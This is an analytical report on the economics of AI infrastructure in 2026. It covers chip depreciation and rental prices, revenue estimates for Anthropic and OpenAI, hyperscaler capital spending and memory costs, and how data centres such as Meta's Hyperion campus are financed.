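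All these payments go to the equipment's owners, and the customers at the end of the chain pay more. Doubling the $356 billion for 2026 to allow for power, staff and profit, as Cahn does, gives about $710 billion. Spreading Cahn's own figure over time gives $680 billion, so about $700 billion is a reasonable estimate of the revenue needed for 2026, assuming that the chips last five years.

### How long do the chips stay useful?

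Companies spread the cost of a chip over its useful life in their accounts, and the yearly share is called depreciation. Most divide the cost evenly, so $740 billion comes to $123 billion a year over six years, or $247 billion over three. Assuming a longer life raises reported profit in the early years but brings in no cash.

Most of the big buyers have lengthened the useful lives they assign to their servers. Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022 and Oracle from four to five in 2023, according to The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025). Meta moved to 5.5 years for most of its servers, which added $2.59 billion to its 2025 net income, according to company filings reviewed by the financial-research firm Hudson Labs. Amazon, however, shortened the lives of some of its servers from six years to five in January 2025. It attributed the change to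 the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, in a filing quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Amazon also retired some equipment early, at a cost of $920 million in the last quarter of 2024, according to the newsletter Deep Quarry.

So two of the largest buyers moved in opposite directions in the same year, despite facing much the same market. The amounts at stake are also growing. CTech, an Israeli business outlet, cites a forecast that depreciation at the four largest companies could exceed $430 billion a year within five years.

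Critics think these useful lives are much too long. The investor Michael Burry made the best-known accusation in November 2025, as the Substack author shittysits describes in *The Useful Life Question*. Burry claimed that five companies would understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, inflating Oracle's 2028 earnings by 26.9% and Meta's by 20.8%. Another critic, Brightman, points out that steel mills and railways had 40 to 45 years to pay for themselves (Fortune, April 2026). Cahn wrote in 2024 that Nvidia's next chip would perform 2.5 times as well for 25% more money, and expected buyers to discover that their older H100s had lost value faster than they thought.

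Part of the disagreement is over what "useful" means. Brightman counts a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers running costs, cost of capital and a yearly share of the purchase price. But the owner can't get the purchase price back by switching the chip off, so will keep it on as long as the rent exceeds the running costs. Zeoli's example is the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020. It rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, down from $4.10, and costs about $0.40 an hour to run. A chip like that can be worth running for years and still be a poor investment for someone who bought it late.

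Physical wear does little to limit how long AI chips stay in use. Zeoli reports that staff at one US supercomputing centre had to replace 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. Google's cloud business kept renting out P100s, which Nvidia launched in 2016, until September 2026.

Rental prices are better evidence. Renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, but by October 2025 the price on a one-year contract had fallen to $1.70 an hour. That decline seemed to support the critics. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) documents the reversal that followed, in which the one-year contract price rose almost 40% in five months, to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier.

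In Zeoli's example, an H100 costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, runs 70% of the time and costs $0.40 an hour to operate. At a 10% cost of capital, its owner needs to earn the following rent throughout the chip's life.

| Years of earning | Rent needed per hour |
|---|---|
| 3 | $3.02 |
| 5 | $2.12 |
| 6 | $1.90 |

At $1.70 an hour, the owner loses money in every case. At $2.35, rental income covers the chip's cost over five years but not over three. Price indexes for late 2026 differ. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the typical advertised price in mid-October was $3.53, compared with $2.74 for transactions. Only the advertised price would be enough to cover the cost over three years.

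Early buyers did well whichever estimate of the chips' useful life is right. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 and rented out at spot prices, the going rate for short rentals, earned about $50,000 after running costs in its first two years, which was more than its purchase price. A buyer who paid $40,000 for one in 2025 missed those earnings and depends on rents staying high.

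Older chips have kept their value better than the critics expected. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* describes how the cloud company CoreWeave has rented out A100s into 2029. According to *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 paper from Ornn, which sells rental-price data, customers were renting 90% of available A100s in September, up from 74% in March. The spot price of A100s rose 20% over the same period, even though suppliers were offering 13% more of them.

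But these prices reflect a shortage. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for AI agents and to expensive memory, which led some operators to delay or cancel new servers. Once supply catches up, old chips will have to compete with newer ones that do far more work per dollar.

Some prices already suggest that buyers expect this. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reported on December 4, 2026, that the spot rental price of Nvidia's newer B200 rose 28% between May and November, while the price of two-year contracts rose only 14%. Ornn's analysts estimate that the five-year price of a B200 is 54% of its one-month price, compared with 80% for the A100, but nobody has offered to trade at those estimates. Chips do eventually become obsolete. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median advertised price of the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and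 November 2026, while the newest group's rose from $2.12 to $5.45, partly because the mix of chips on offer changed.

On this evidence, a useful life of three years looks too pessimistic for chips bought up to 2023, and five or six years is plausible for later ones if demand keeps growing. Estimates of useful life therefore depend partly on the assumption that investment will continue.

Growth also makes reported profits look higher. Chips earn most when they are new, but companies charge the same depreciation every year, so a fleet full of new chips looks unusually profitable. In Zeoli's model, depreciation equals 29% of the cash the chips earn when the fleet is growing 75% a year, and 40% when it isn't growing. If the buyers stopped expanding, their margins on AI computing would shrink by about ten percentage points over the following years, even if every chip earned what its owner expected.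 Today's margins, which investors may take as a reason to fund more growth, are therefore partly a result of growth.

### Other estimates of required revenue

The consulting firm Bain used a different method and reached a much higher figure. Its *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) estimates that meeting demand for AI computing in 2030 would take about $500 billion of capital spending a year. Based on how much of their revenue cloud companies can sustainably invest, Bain concluded that this spending would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue, four times as much.

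Bain estimated that $800 billion of the $2 trillion would be missing even if companies moved all the money they spend on their own computers to the cloud and reinvested their savings from using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research. Its press release, *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025), calls the whole $2 trillion new revenue, although some of it would come from existing IT budgets.

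Spending $500 billion a year for five years would require about $660 billion a year in cost recovery, a third of Bain's figure. The figures differ so much because the cost-recovery figure is the least that the equipment's owners can accept, while Bain's ratio is typical of a healthy cloud business, which also pays for engineers, electricity, software and sales, and makes a profit. A company can invest well over a quarter of its revenue for several years if it borrows or accepts lower profits, so falling short of Bain's figure wouldn't force it to stop investing. But hyperscalers' spending passed $500 billion a year in 2026, four years earlier than Bain forecast. At the same ratio, spending $740 billion a year would require about $3 trillion in annual revenue.

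The lowest of these estimates comes from J.P. Morgan Asset Management, which calculates that a 10% return on current AI investments could require $650 billion of revenue a year, equivalent to $35 a month from every iPhone user. That is close to the roughly $700 billion from the cost-recovery method, but far too little for everything companies plan to build. The bank JPMorgan expects AI capital spending to total $5.5 trillion through 2030, up from an earlier forecast of $5.1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). Even if all of the $650 billion a year went to repaying $5.1 trillion at 10%, the assets would have to last about 16 years, which buildings may do but no AI chip has yet done.

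| Estimate | Spending | Revenue required | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn | $750 billion, in 2026 | $1.5 trillion | The chips' whole life |
| Cost recovery over five years, before running costs and profit | $740 billion, in 2026 | $195 billion | Each year for five years |
| Bain | $500 billion every year | $2 trillion | Every year |
| J.P. Morgan Asset Management | Current AI investments | $650 billion | Every year |

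## How much does AI earn, and how fast is that growing?

Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, five to six times as much as a year earlier. *AI in 2030* assumed two- to threefold growth a year. But if both companies only repeat that quarter in the last three months of the year, their 2026 revenue will be about $83 billion, far less than the roughly $700 billion that the year's data-centre costs require.

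### Earned revenue and run-rate revenue

A company's accounts record what it earned over a quarter or a year, whereas a run rate scales up recent sales to a full year. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and a month of subscription fees by 12, then adding the two (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*). Its run rate was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, while it had earned about $35 billion in the 12 months to September.

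Both numbers are correct. Anthropic's sales have grown so fast that a yearly total is out of date by the end of the year, so the run rate is more current. But it is less stable, because one strong month can raise it and customers who pay by usage can cut back at any time. It may also include money from customers whom Anthropic later finds breaking its rules. According to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, such customers brought in 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

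### Anthropic

Anthropic's full accounts first became public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 to sell shares on the stock market. An amendment a week later added third-quarter results. The table uses figures that Sacra and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, took from these filings, with some first-quarter entries calculated by subtraction.

| Anthropic in 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
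|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Compute and infrastructure cost | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute cost per dollar of revenue | $0.72 | $0.48 | $0.58 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

In early 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar it earned. By the second quarter of 2026, it spent 48 cents, including compute for research and training as well as for serving customers. This is the best evidence so far that an AI lab's revenue can grow faster than its spending on compute.

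The ratio then got worse in the third quarter, when the compute bill rose 78% and revenue rose 47%. About half of the bill, $5.0 billion, was for computing that Anthropic rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The quarter's operating loss includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

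Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that arose because investors hold notes that convert into shares, and those notes gained value along with the company. Cash flow is a better guide than the net loss. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, after using up $2 billion in the same months of 2025. This is before capital expenditure, so free cash flow would be lower.

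One quarter of 47% growth, in the third quarter of 2026, is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown at Anthropic, because its growth has dipped to about this rate before. In the last quarter of 2025, its revenue grew 48% to $2.0 billion, calculated from the yearly and nine-month totals. Growth then jumped to 132% and 144% in the next two quarters. But in late 2025 Anthropic was still adding more dollars of revenue each quarter than in the one before. In the third quarter of 2026 it added $5.4 billion, down from $6.8 billion, the first such fall since at least the start of 2025.

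Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mostly blames the products for the slowdown. Users disliked several of Anthropic's models, its Fable model had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Some people also claim that customers use less AI in the summer. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and the first figure published afterwards, a rise of about 14% in the run rate in October, fits that. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, takes seriously the possibility that demand for the company's coding tools is nearing saturation. Anthropic warns investors that its growth will slow, perhaps sharply.

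### OpenAI

OpenAI hasn't published accounts, so its figures come from leaked documents and from people who heard them on investor calls. Revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $6.7 billion in the second and almost three times as much as a year earlier (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for each dollar it earned, down from $2.50 in the second quarter but still much more per dollar than Anthropic spends.

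OpenAI's growth sped up that summer, from 18% a quarter to almost 50%, while Anthropic's slowed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's faster growth to new models, AI agents and aggressive price cuts. Some of Anthropic's slowdown may therefore have come from customers moving to OpenAI, which makes no difference to how much AI earns overall. But switching can't explain all of it, because the two companies' combined revenue growth also fell, from about 75% in the second quarter to 48% in the third.

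Newspapers reported both $50 billion and $70 billion as OpenAI's run rate at the end of September. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* that OpenAI told investors the figure was approaching $50 billion. By one account, the $70 billion figure came from investors trying to compare OpenAI with Anthropic; by another, it came from a single investor's estimate. OpenAI expects to reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

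The comparison is difficult because the laboratories record sales through cloud companies differently. If a business buys $100 of AI through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the $20 as a marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. For some of these sales, OpenAI would record only the $80 it receives. Accounting rules allow both methods. Anthropic's is more useful for estimating what customers pay for AI, and adding the two companies' revenues together slightly understates that total.

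### The cloud companies

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, took in $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 39% more than a year earlier, and Google's cloud revenue grew 103%. Much of what they sell, such as file storage and website hosting, has nothing to do with AI. The AI revenue includes what AI laboratories pay them, and Amazon doesn't disclose how much of its cloud revenue comes from Anthropic.

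AWS's quarterly revenue rose by about $13 billion over the year, while Anthropic's quarterly compute bill rose by nearly $8 billion, from about $2 billion. If all of that extra spending had gone to Amazon, it would account for roughly 60% of AWS's growth. The true share is smaller because Anthropic also rents from Google and others, although Amazon earns something from reselling Claude models. Nobody outside the companies can narrow the estimate much further.

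Order backlogs, the contracts that cloud companies have signed but not yet fulfilled, have the same problem in a stronger form. For example, Anthropic has promised to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud. An order like that becomes revenue for Google only if Anthropic's customers or investors eventually supply the money.

Profits can mislead too, because they can include gains that don't come from customers paying for AI. Amazon's second-quarter profit, for example, included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly on its stake in Anthropic.

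### Counting each payment once

One customer's payment can be counted in several companies' revenue. The customer pays an AI laboratory, the laboratory pays a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company buys chips from Nvidia. All three sellers can truthfully call the money they receive AI revenue.

Here is a small invented economy with six payments in one year. An end customer is anyone who uses the AI instead of reselling it.

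| Payment | Amount | Does an end customer pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| People and businesses pay a laboratory | $70 | Yes |
| Programmers pay a company that makes a coding tool | $50 | Yes |
| The coding-tool company pays the laboratory for its model | $30 | No |
| The laboratory pays a cloud company | $60 | No |
| A bank pays the cloud company to run the bank's own AI model | $20 | Yes |
| The cloud company buys chips | $90 | No |

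The sellers report a combined $320 of AI revenue, but end customers pay only $140. The laboratory's revenue alone, $100, is too low a figure because it leaves out what the bank pays and part of what the programmers pay. The cloud company takes in $80 and spends $90 on chips, so some of the money for chips must come from its other businesses, lenders or shareholders.

Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS together reported $73 billion of revenue for the third quarter. That total counts twice whatever Anthropic paid Amazon for computing, and it includes all of AWS's non-AI business.

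The $27 billion that the two laboratories earned is a better starting point, and can be treated as a minimum. It excludes revenue from AI that Google, Microsoft and others sell directly, the markup that coding-tool companies charge their users, and the extra revenue from advertising that AI has made more effective. The excluded revenue may be large. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and the other leading developers together used less than half. The remaining chips presumably earn or save their owners some money, but the largest gap in the public figures is the amount.

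### Has the premise held?

*AI in 2030* assumes that AI revenue will grow 2–3x a year, which would bring it to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. In the year since the paper appeared, growth has more than met that assumption. OpenAI's revenue grew almost 3x in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic's grew 12x. At their third-quarter pace, the two companies together earn about $108 billion a year. Even if that only doubles annually from now on, it will pass $200 billion in late 2027.

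Anthropic's revenue has also grown faster than the company forecast. At the start of 2026, it expected to earn up to $18 billion that year and $55 billion in 2027 (Muppidi, *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%*). It had earned $33 billion by September. If it earns only as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for the year will be about $50 billion, close to its forecast for 2027.

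One year is a short test of a premise that has to hold until 2030, and most of the surprise came from one company. The argument also requires revenue to grow at least as fast as costs. Anthropic's revenue rose 12x over the year, while its compute costs rose almost 5x. OpenAI's revenue barely kept pace with its costs, if at all. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about 3x a year, roughly as fast as its revenue. At equal growth rates the gap between the two still widens, so OpenAI can meet the premise of *AI in 2030* exactly and still need more outside money every year.

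Cloud revenue has grown more slowly. AWS's revenue growth of 39% is well below the 70% annual growth in hyperscalers' capital spending, although Google's cloud revenue has grown faster than AWS's.

### How broad is the demand?

AI use is spreading much more slowly than the laboratories' revenue is growing. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it every day. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, a share no higher than before.

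If the number of users rises gradually while revenue multiplies, existing customers must be paying more. This is happening at Anthropic, where customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much as they did then. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900, and many of them were probably small customers before. This group provides 74% of revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers provide the rest.

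AI agents help explain how spending can rise so fast without many new users. Asking a chatbot a question uses the model once, but an agent fixing a bug may call the model many times as it reads files, makes changes and runs tests. Anthropic gets most of its revenue, 79% in 2026, from fees based on usage.

Demand is also quite concentrated. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each, though their share fell to 21% in the third quarter. Few customers have committed to future spending. At the end of September, Anthropic's signed contracts were worth $13.8 billion in future revenue, less than it had earned in the previous three months.

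Three-quarters of US businesses have yet to start using AI, so revenue could grow as they adopt it, though they may never spend as much as current users. The firms that gain most from AI, above all those that write software, probably bought it first. McKinsey's figure is more worrying, because a company that sees no effect on its profits has little reason to multiply its AI budget. But the figure doesn't show how large the effect is at the 37% of companies that do see one, and those companies may account for most of the spending.

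### The dispute over what comes next

In his letter to investors for the third quarter of 2026, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs an AI investment fund, predicts that AI laboratories will pass a revenue run rate of $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The latest run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI add up to about $131 billion, so they would have to grow almost eightfold in 14 months.

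| | Growth in run rate, per month |
|---|---|
| **Needed to reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027** | |
| Anthropic and OpenAI together | 16% |
| Anthropic alone | 20% |
| **Recent growth** | |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 to October 2026 | 25% |
| Anthropic, July to October 2026 | 7% |
| Anthropic, October 2026 only | 14% |
| OpenAI, end of June to end of September 2026 | 19% |

Using $70 billion for OpenAI instead of $50 billion, to match Anthropic's accounting, lowers the first figure only to about 14%. OpenAI's run rate would have to grow 12% a month to reach the $70 billion the company forecasts for the end of December.

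Growth of 16% a month is 5.7x a year, close to how fast the two companies' combined revenue grew over the past year. For Aschenbrenner's forecast to come true, growth doesn't have to accelerate, but it does have to stay at that pace while the companies get eight times bigger. Anthropic's growth since July has been less than half the required rate. At 3x a year, the top of the range in *AI in 2030*, the two run rates would reach about $470 billion by the end of 2027 and $1 trillion around September 2028. Aschenbrenner's date would then be wrong by less than a year, and the investment assumption would be well supported.

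Torsten Slok, chief economist at the asset manager Apollo, is more doubtful. He points to the falling price of tokens, the pieces of text that laboratories charge for, and to cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the price of a token halves every year, customers have to use six times as many tokens each year for revenue to triple.

So far, usage has grown more than enough to make up for lower prices. OpenAI cut its prices, and its revenue rose by almost half in a quarter. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, its revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%, so Anthropic's own price cuts explain little of the drop in its growth rate from 144%. The $600 million doesn't include revenue lost from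 customers who left for something cheaper, which is closer to what Slok has in mind.

Some customers have found alternatives. The company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, and American firms run the newer Kimi K3 for businesses that want their data kept in the US. A laboratory can keep its prices up only by staying ahead of models like these. Azhar (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. This makes revenue weaker as independent evidence that investment will continue, because today's customers are paying for the results of very recent spending on research and training, and many might leave within a year if that spending stopped.

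Open-weight models threaten the laboratories more than they threaten the owners of data centres. A business that switches from Claude to Kimi still has to pay for the chips that run the model, and if it uses far more AI because of the lower price, total demand for chips could rise. But the firms that host open-weight models don't pay for the next frontier training run. If customers move to them in large numbers, the world's computing capacity could keep growing while the largest training runs, which most projections are about, fall behind their trend.

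## Who pays for the data centres, and how much is borrowed?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have so far paid for their data centres mostly with cash from established businesses such as advertising, software, shopping and ordinary cloud computing. Their combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) was $62 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, 70% less than a year earlier. If their spending keeps growing at its recent rate, they will have to raise part of the money from lenders and shareholders.

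### Capital expenditure since 2024

According to Zeoli, the four companies spent about $230 billion in 2024 and $380 billion in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' guidance and finds that they plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. On these figures, spending grew about 1.7x in 2025 and would grow about 1.9x in 2026. The two sources differ slightly in what they count. Fitzgerald includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat as purchases, and gets about $250 billion for 2024.

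In the third quarter of 2026 alone they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Change on a year earlier | Guidance for 2026 | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $220 billion | −$42.4 billion (12 months) |
| Google (Alphabet) | $51.4 billion | +114% | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion (quarter) |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +30% | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion (quarter) |
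| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion (quarter) |

These figures agree with the companies' published results, apart from small differences in what they include. Amazon's $78.7 billion, for example, includes finance leases, and its purchases of property and equipment alone came to $77.3 billion. Amazon spent $128 billion in all of 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

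Guidance has mostly risen during the year, from a total of about $640 billion in January. Most recently, Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity it had arranged to use. The cut doesn't suggest that Microsoft wants less computing power.

Professional forecasters have badly underestimated this growth. The market research firm TrendForce predicted in *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) that eight large cloud companies, the big four and four Chinese or smaller American rivals, would raise their spending by about 24% in 2026. It now expects growth of 106%, to $957 billion, for the same eight companies plus ByteDance. It forecasts more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

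### How much of the rise is higher prices?

Much of the extra spending goes on more expensive components, especially memory chips. According to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), contract prices for the main type of server memory rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and were on course to rise about another 270% in 2026. TrendForce estimates that memory accounts for 47% of the cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026.

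As a rough calculation, suppose the companies spent $100 in 2025 and spend $206 in 2026. At TrendForce's share, $97 of the $206 goes on memory. Gartner (2026), another research firm, forecast in April that prices of DRAM, the most important kind of memory, would rise 125% in 2026. If all memory costs 2.25 times as much as in 2025, the $97 of memory would have cost $43 at 2025 prices, and the total would have been $152. Spending roughly doubles, but the companies get only about 50% more equipment. With TrendForce's steeper price rise, they would get about 35% more.

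Server counts are consistent with this. TrendForce expects shipments of AI servers to grow 32% in 2026. The research firm IDC found that revenue from servers of all kinds rose 52% in the year to the second quarter, while the number sold rose 15%. New servers are also more powerful than older ones, so computing power grows faster than server shipments.

Other evidence points to a smaller price effect. Dell's revenue from AI servers doubled in a year, which the company attributed mainly to selling more of them. Rising component costs accounted for about $25 billion, or 13%, of the $190 billion Microsoft planned to spend as of May, according to TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026). Memory prices have kept rising since then.

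TrendForce's forecast that memory will reach 68% of spending in 2027 is harder to believe. If total spending goes from $957 billion to about $1.53 trillion, spending on everything else would fall from $507 billion to $490 billion, even though TrendForce also expects shipments of AI servers to grow by 36%. Alphabet spent about 35% of its infrastructure budget on data-centre buildings in the third quarter of 2026. That leaves about 65% for servers and networking together, less than TrendForce forecasts for memory alone. Memory's true share is probably lower, at least for Alphabet, but memory could still account for much of the increase in spending in 2027.

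Some of the spending also pays for equipment that will arrive later. TrendForce reports that some suppliers want payment in advance. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell’Oro* (2026) reports that the research firm Dell'Oro thinks some buyers may have ordered early to avoid price rises. Early orders and payments shift spending from later years into 2026.

More expensive components reduce the number of operations that each dollar buys. A forecaster who multiplies 2026's spending growth by past improvements in price-performance will therefore overestimate the growth in computing power. Forecasters could also underestimate it, because if memory prices fall once manufacturers have built more factories, computing power could grow quickly even if spending hardly rises.

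### Why profitable companies run out of cash

Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and still had negative free cash flow, because depreciation lags behind spending. It spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment that quarter but deducted only $8.4 billion in depreciation from its profit (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). The spending will reduce profit later, as depreciation grows.

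AI spending is the main reason for Amazon's shortfall. Over 12 months, its operating cash flow rose by $37.6 billion to $168.3 billion, but its net purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion (Amazon, 2026). It now spends about $1.25 on property and equipment for every dollar its operations bring in.

The results at Alphabet and Meta partly reflect other payments. Alphabet built up an inventory of the AI chips it has begun selling to other companies, and paid a fine to the European Commission. Changes in inventory, unpaid bills and similar items used $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. Without that swing of about $21 billion, Alphabet's free cash flow would have been around +$12 billion. But its guidance implies capital expenditure of $63–73 billion in the next quarter, so the shortfall may well continue. Meta's shortfall was only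 $2.1 billion, and *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) describes billions of dollars in legal settlements that also reduced its cash.

Microsoft is the exception, partly because its capital expenditure has grown much more slowly. About 75% of that spending now goes on short-lived equipment such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). This equipment starts earning money soon after delivery, but Microsoft will have to replace it sooner.

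Together, the four companies could still have paid for everything they bought in the past year from operating cash, but that looks unlikely to be true next year. They spent $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and probably about $125 billion in the last quarter of 2025, judging by the quarters before and after it. Adding their $62 billion of free cash flow gives operating cash of roughly $700 billion a year. This estimate is a little too high because the spending figures include finance leases, which companies don't pay for up front.

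Alphabet's operating cash flow grew 13% in the first nine months of 2026, and Amazon's grew 29% over 12 months. If the four companies' combined operating cash flow grows at a rate between these two in 2027, it will reach $790–900 billion. Fitzgerald considers capital expenditure of $1 trillion likely in 2027, which would exceed that cash flow by $100–210 billion. If spending instead grows 1.7x, in line with the recent trend, it will be about $1.24 trillion and the gap will be $340–450 billion. Dividends and share buybacks would widen the gap in either case.

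### Bonds, private credit and new shares

Operating cash is the easiest money for managers to use, since the company pays no interest on it and doesn't need a lender's approval. Managers can free more of it by cutting share buybacks, as Alphabet did when it stopped them in the third quarter.

Companies usually sell bonds next. A company with a high credit rating can borrow for decades at low interest rates, and its shareholders keep whatever profit remains after interest. If it doesn't want more debt on its balance sheet, it can have a separate company borrow the money and build the data centre, then rent it from that company. The separate company can sell bonds or use private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. This arrangement tends to cost more than borrowing directly. Companies usually issue new shares last, because these give buyers a permanent claim on future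 profits. Some AI companies also get money from their suppliers.

The largest companies don't follow this order strictly. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter, more than four times its cash shortfall. The bonds alone would have covered that shortfall, so it was probably raising money for later spending while investors were willing to provide it. Microsoft, which had no shortfall, began a bond sale of at least $25 billion in October. Investors ordered 4.6 times as much as it offered, according to 钛媒体's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026). Meta has created a class of non-voting shares that would in theory let it raise around $700 billion without weakening existing shareholders' control.

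钛媒体 reports that technology companies with lower credit ratings now pay noticeably more to borrow. Even for Meta, the price of five-year insurance against default hit a record high at one point. Smaller companies also have trouble selling shares. The Information's *Wall Street and Silicon Valley Split Over AI's Price Tag* reports that unease in the stock market has delayed several medium-sized offerings.

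### Who loses if Meta leaves Hyperion?

Meta is using outside money for Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana, and for another project in Texas. Together they should cost $41 billion. Fitzgerald reports that Meta will provide 20% of this and rent the Texas facility from 2028 and the Louisiana one from 2029. Outside investors therefore have to provide about $33 billion. This won't appear in Meta's capital expenditure, so the capex figures understate how much construction is under way.

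Under the deal Meta announced in October 2025, a joint venture owns the Hyperion campus. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl hold 80% of the venture and Meta holds 20%. The venture borrowed from bond investors, the largest of which was the asset manager PIMCO, and the venture, not Meta, owes that debt. The venture pays for the buildings and the power, cooling and network equipment, all of which should outlast several generations of chips.

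Meta's first lease runs for four years, with options to extend. Few lenders would finance such a specialised campus on a four-year lease alone, so Meta also gave the venture a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta may have to pay the venture part of the difference, up to a limit.

An invented example shows how a guarantee of this kind divides the losses. A campus costs $100, with $80 coming from lenders and $20 from the owners. When the tenant leaves, the venture still owes $70. The tenant has guaranteed that the campus will be worth at least $70, but will pay no more than $20.

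| Value of the campus when the tenant leaves | Tenant pays | Lenders recover, of $70 | Owners recover, of $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $0 | $70 | $20 |
| $60 | $10 | $70 | $0 |
| $40 | $20 | $60 | $0 |

If a data centre's value falls, the owners lose first, and Meta is one of Hyperion's owners. The guarantee protects the lenders until the tenant's payment reaches its limit, and the lenders bear any loss beyond that.

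This arrangement gives Meta more flexibility than borrowing the money itself, but Meta would still have to pay to leave. Lenders face the risk that Meta would be most likely to leave when demand for AI computing was weak everywhere. Other companies would then have little use for the campus, so its value would be low just when the lenders were depending on it.

### What changes when lenders supply the money

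If a company pays for data centres from its own cash, its managers can keep building through a bad year, even if investors disagree. But the company still depends on its other businesses for that cash. A fall in advertising revenue, for instance, would leave Google and Meta with less to spend on AI.

Borrowing adds more ways for the spending to slow. Interest rates may rise, a rating agency may downgrade the borrower, or lenders may decide they already own enough AI debt. Any of these can happen within weeks, even while customers are still buying more AI.

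Higher interest rates affect buildings much more than chips. By the cost-recovery formula used earlier, raising the cost of capital from 6% to 8% adds about 17% to the yearly payment on a building that lasts 20 years, but only about 5% on a chip that lasts five. A moderate rise in rates is therefore unlikely to make chips unaffordable. A more serious problem would be lenders refusing to lend at any reasonable rate, or demanding that borrowers put in much more of their own money.

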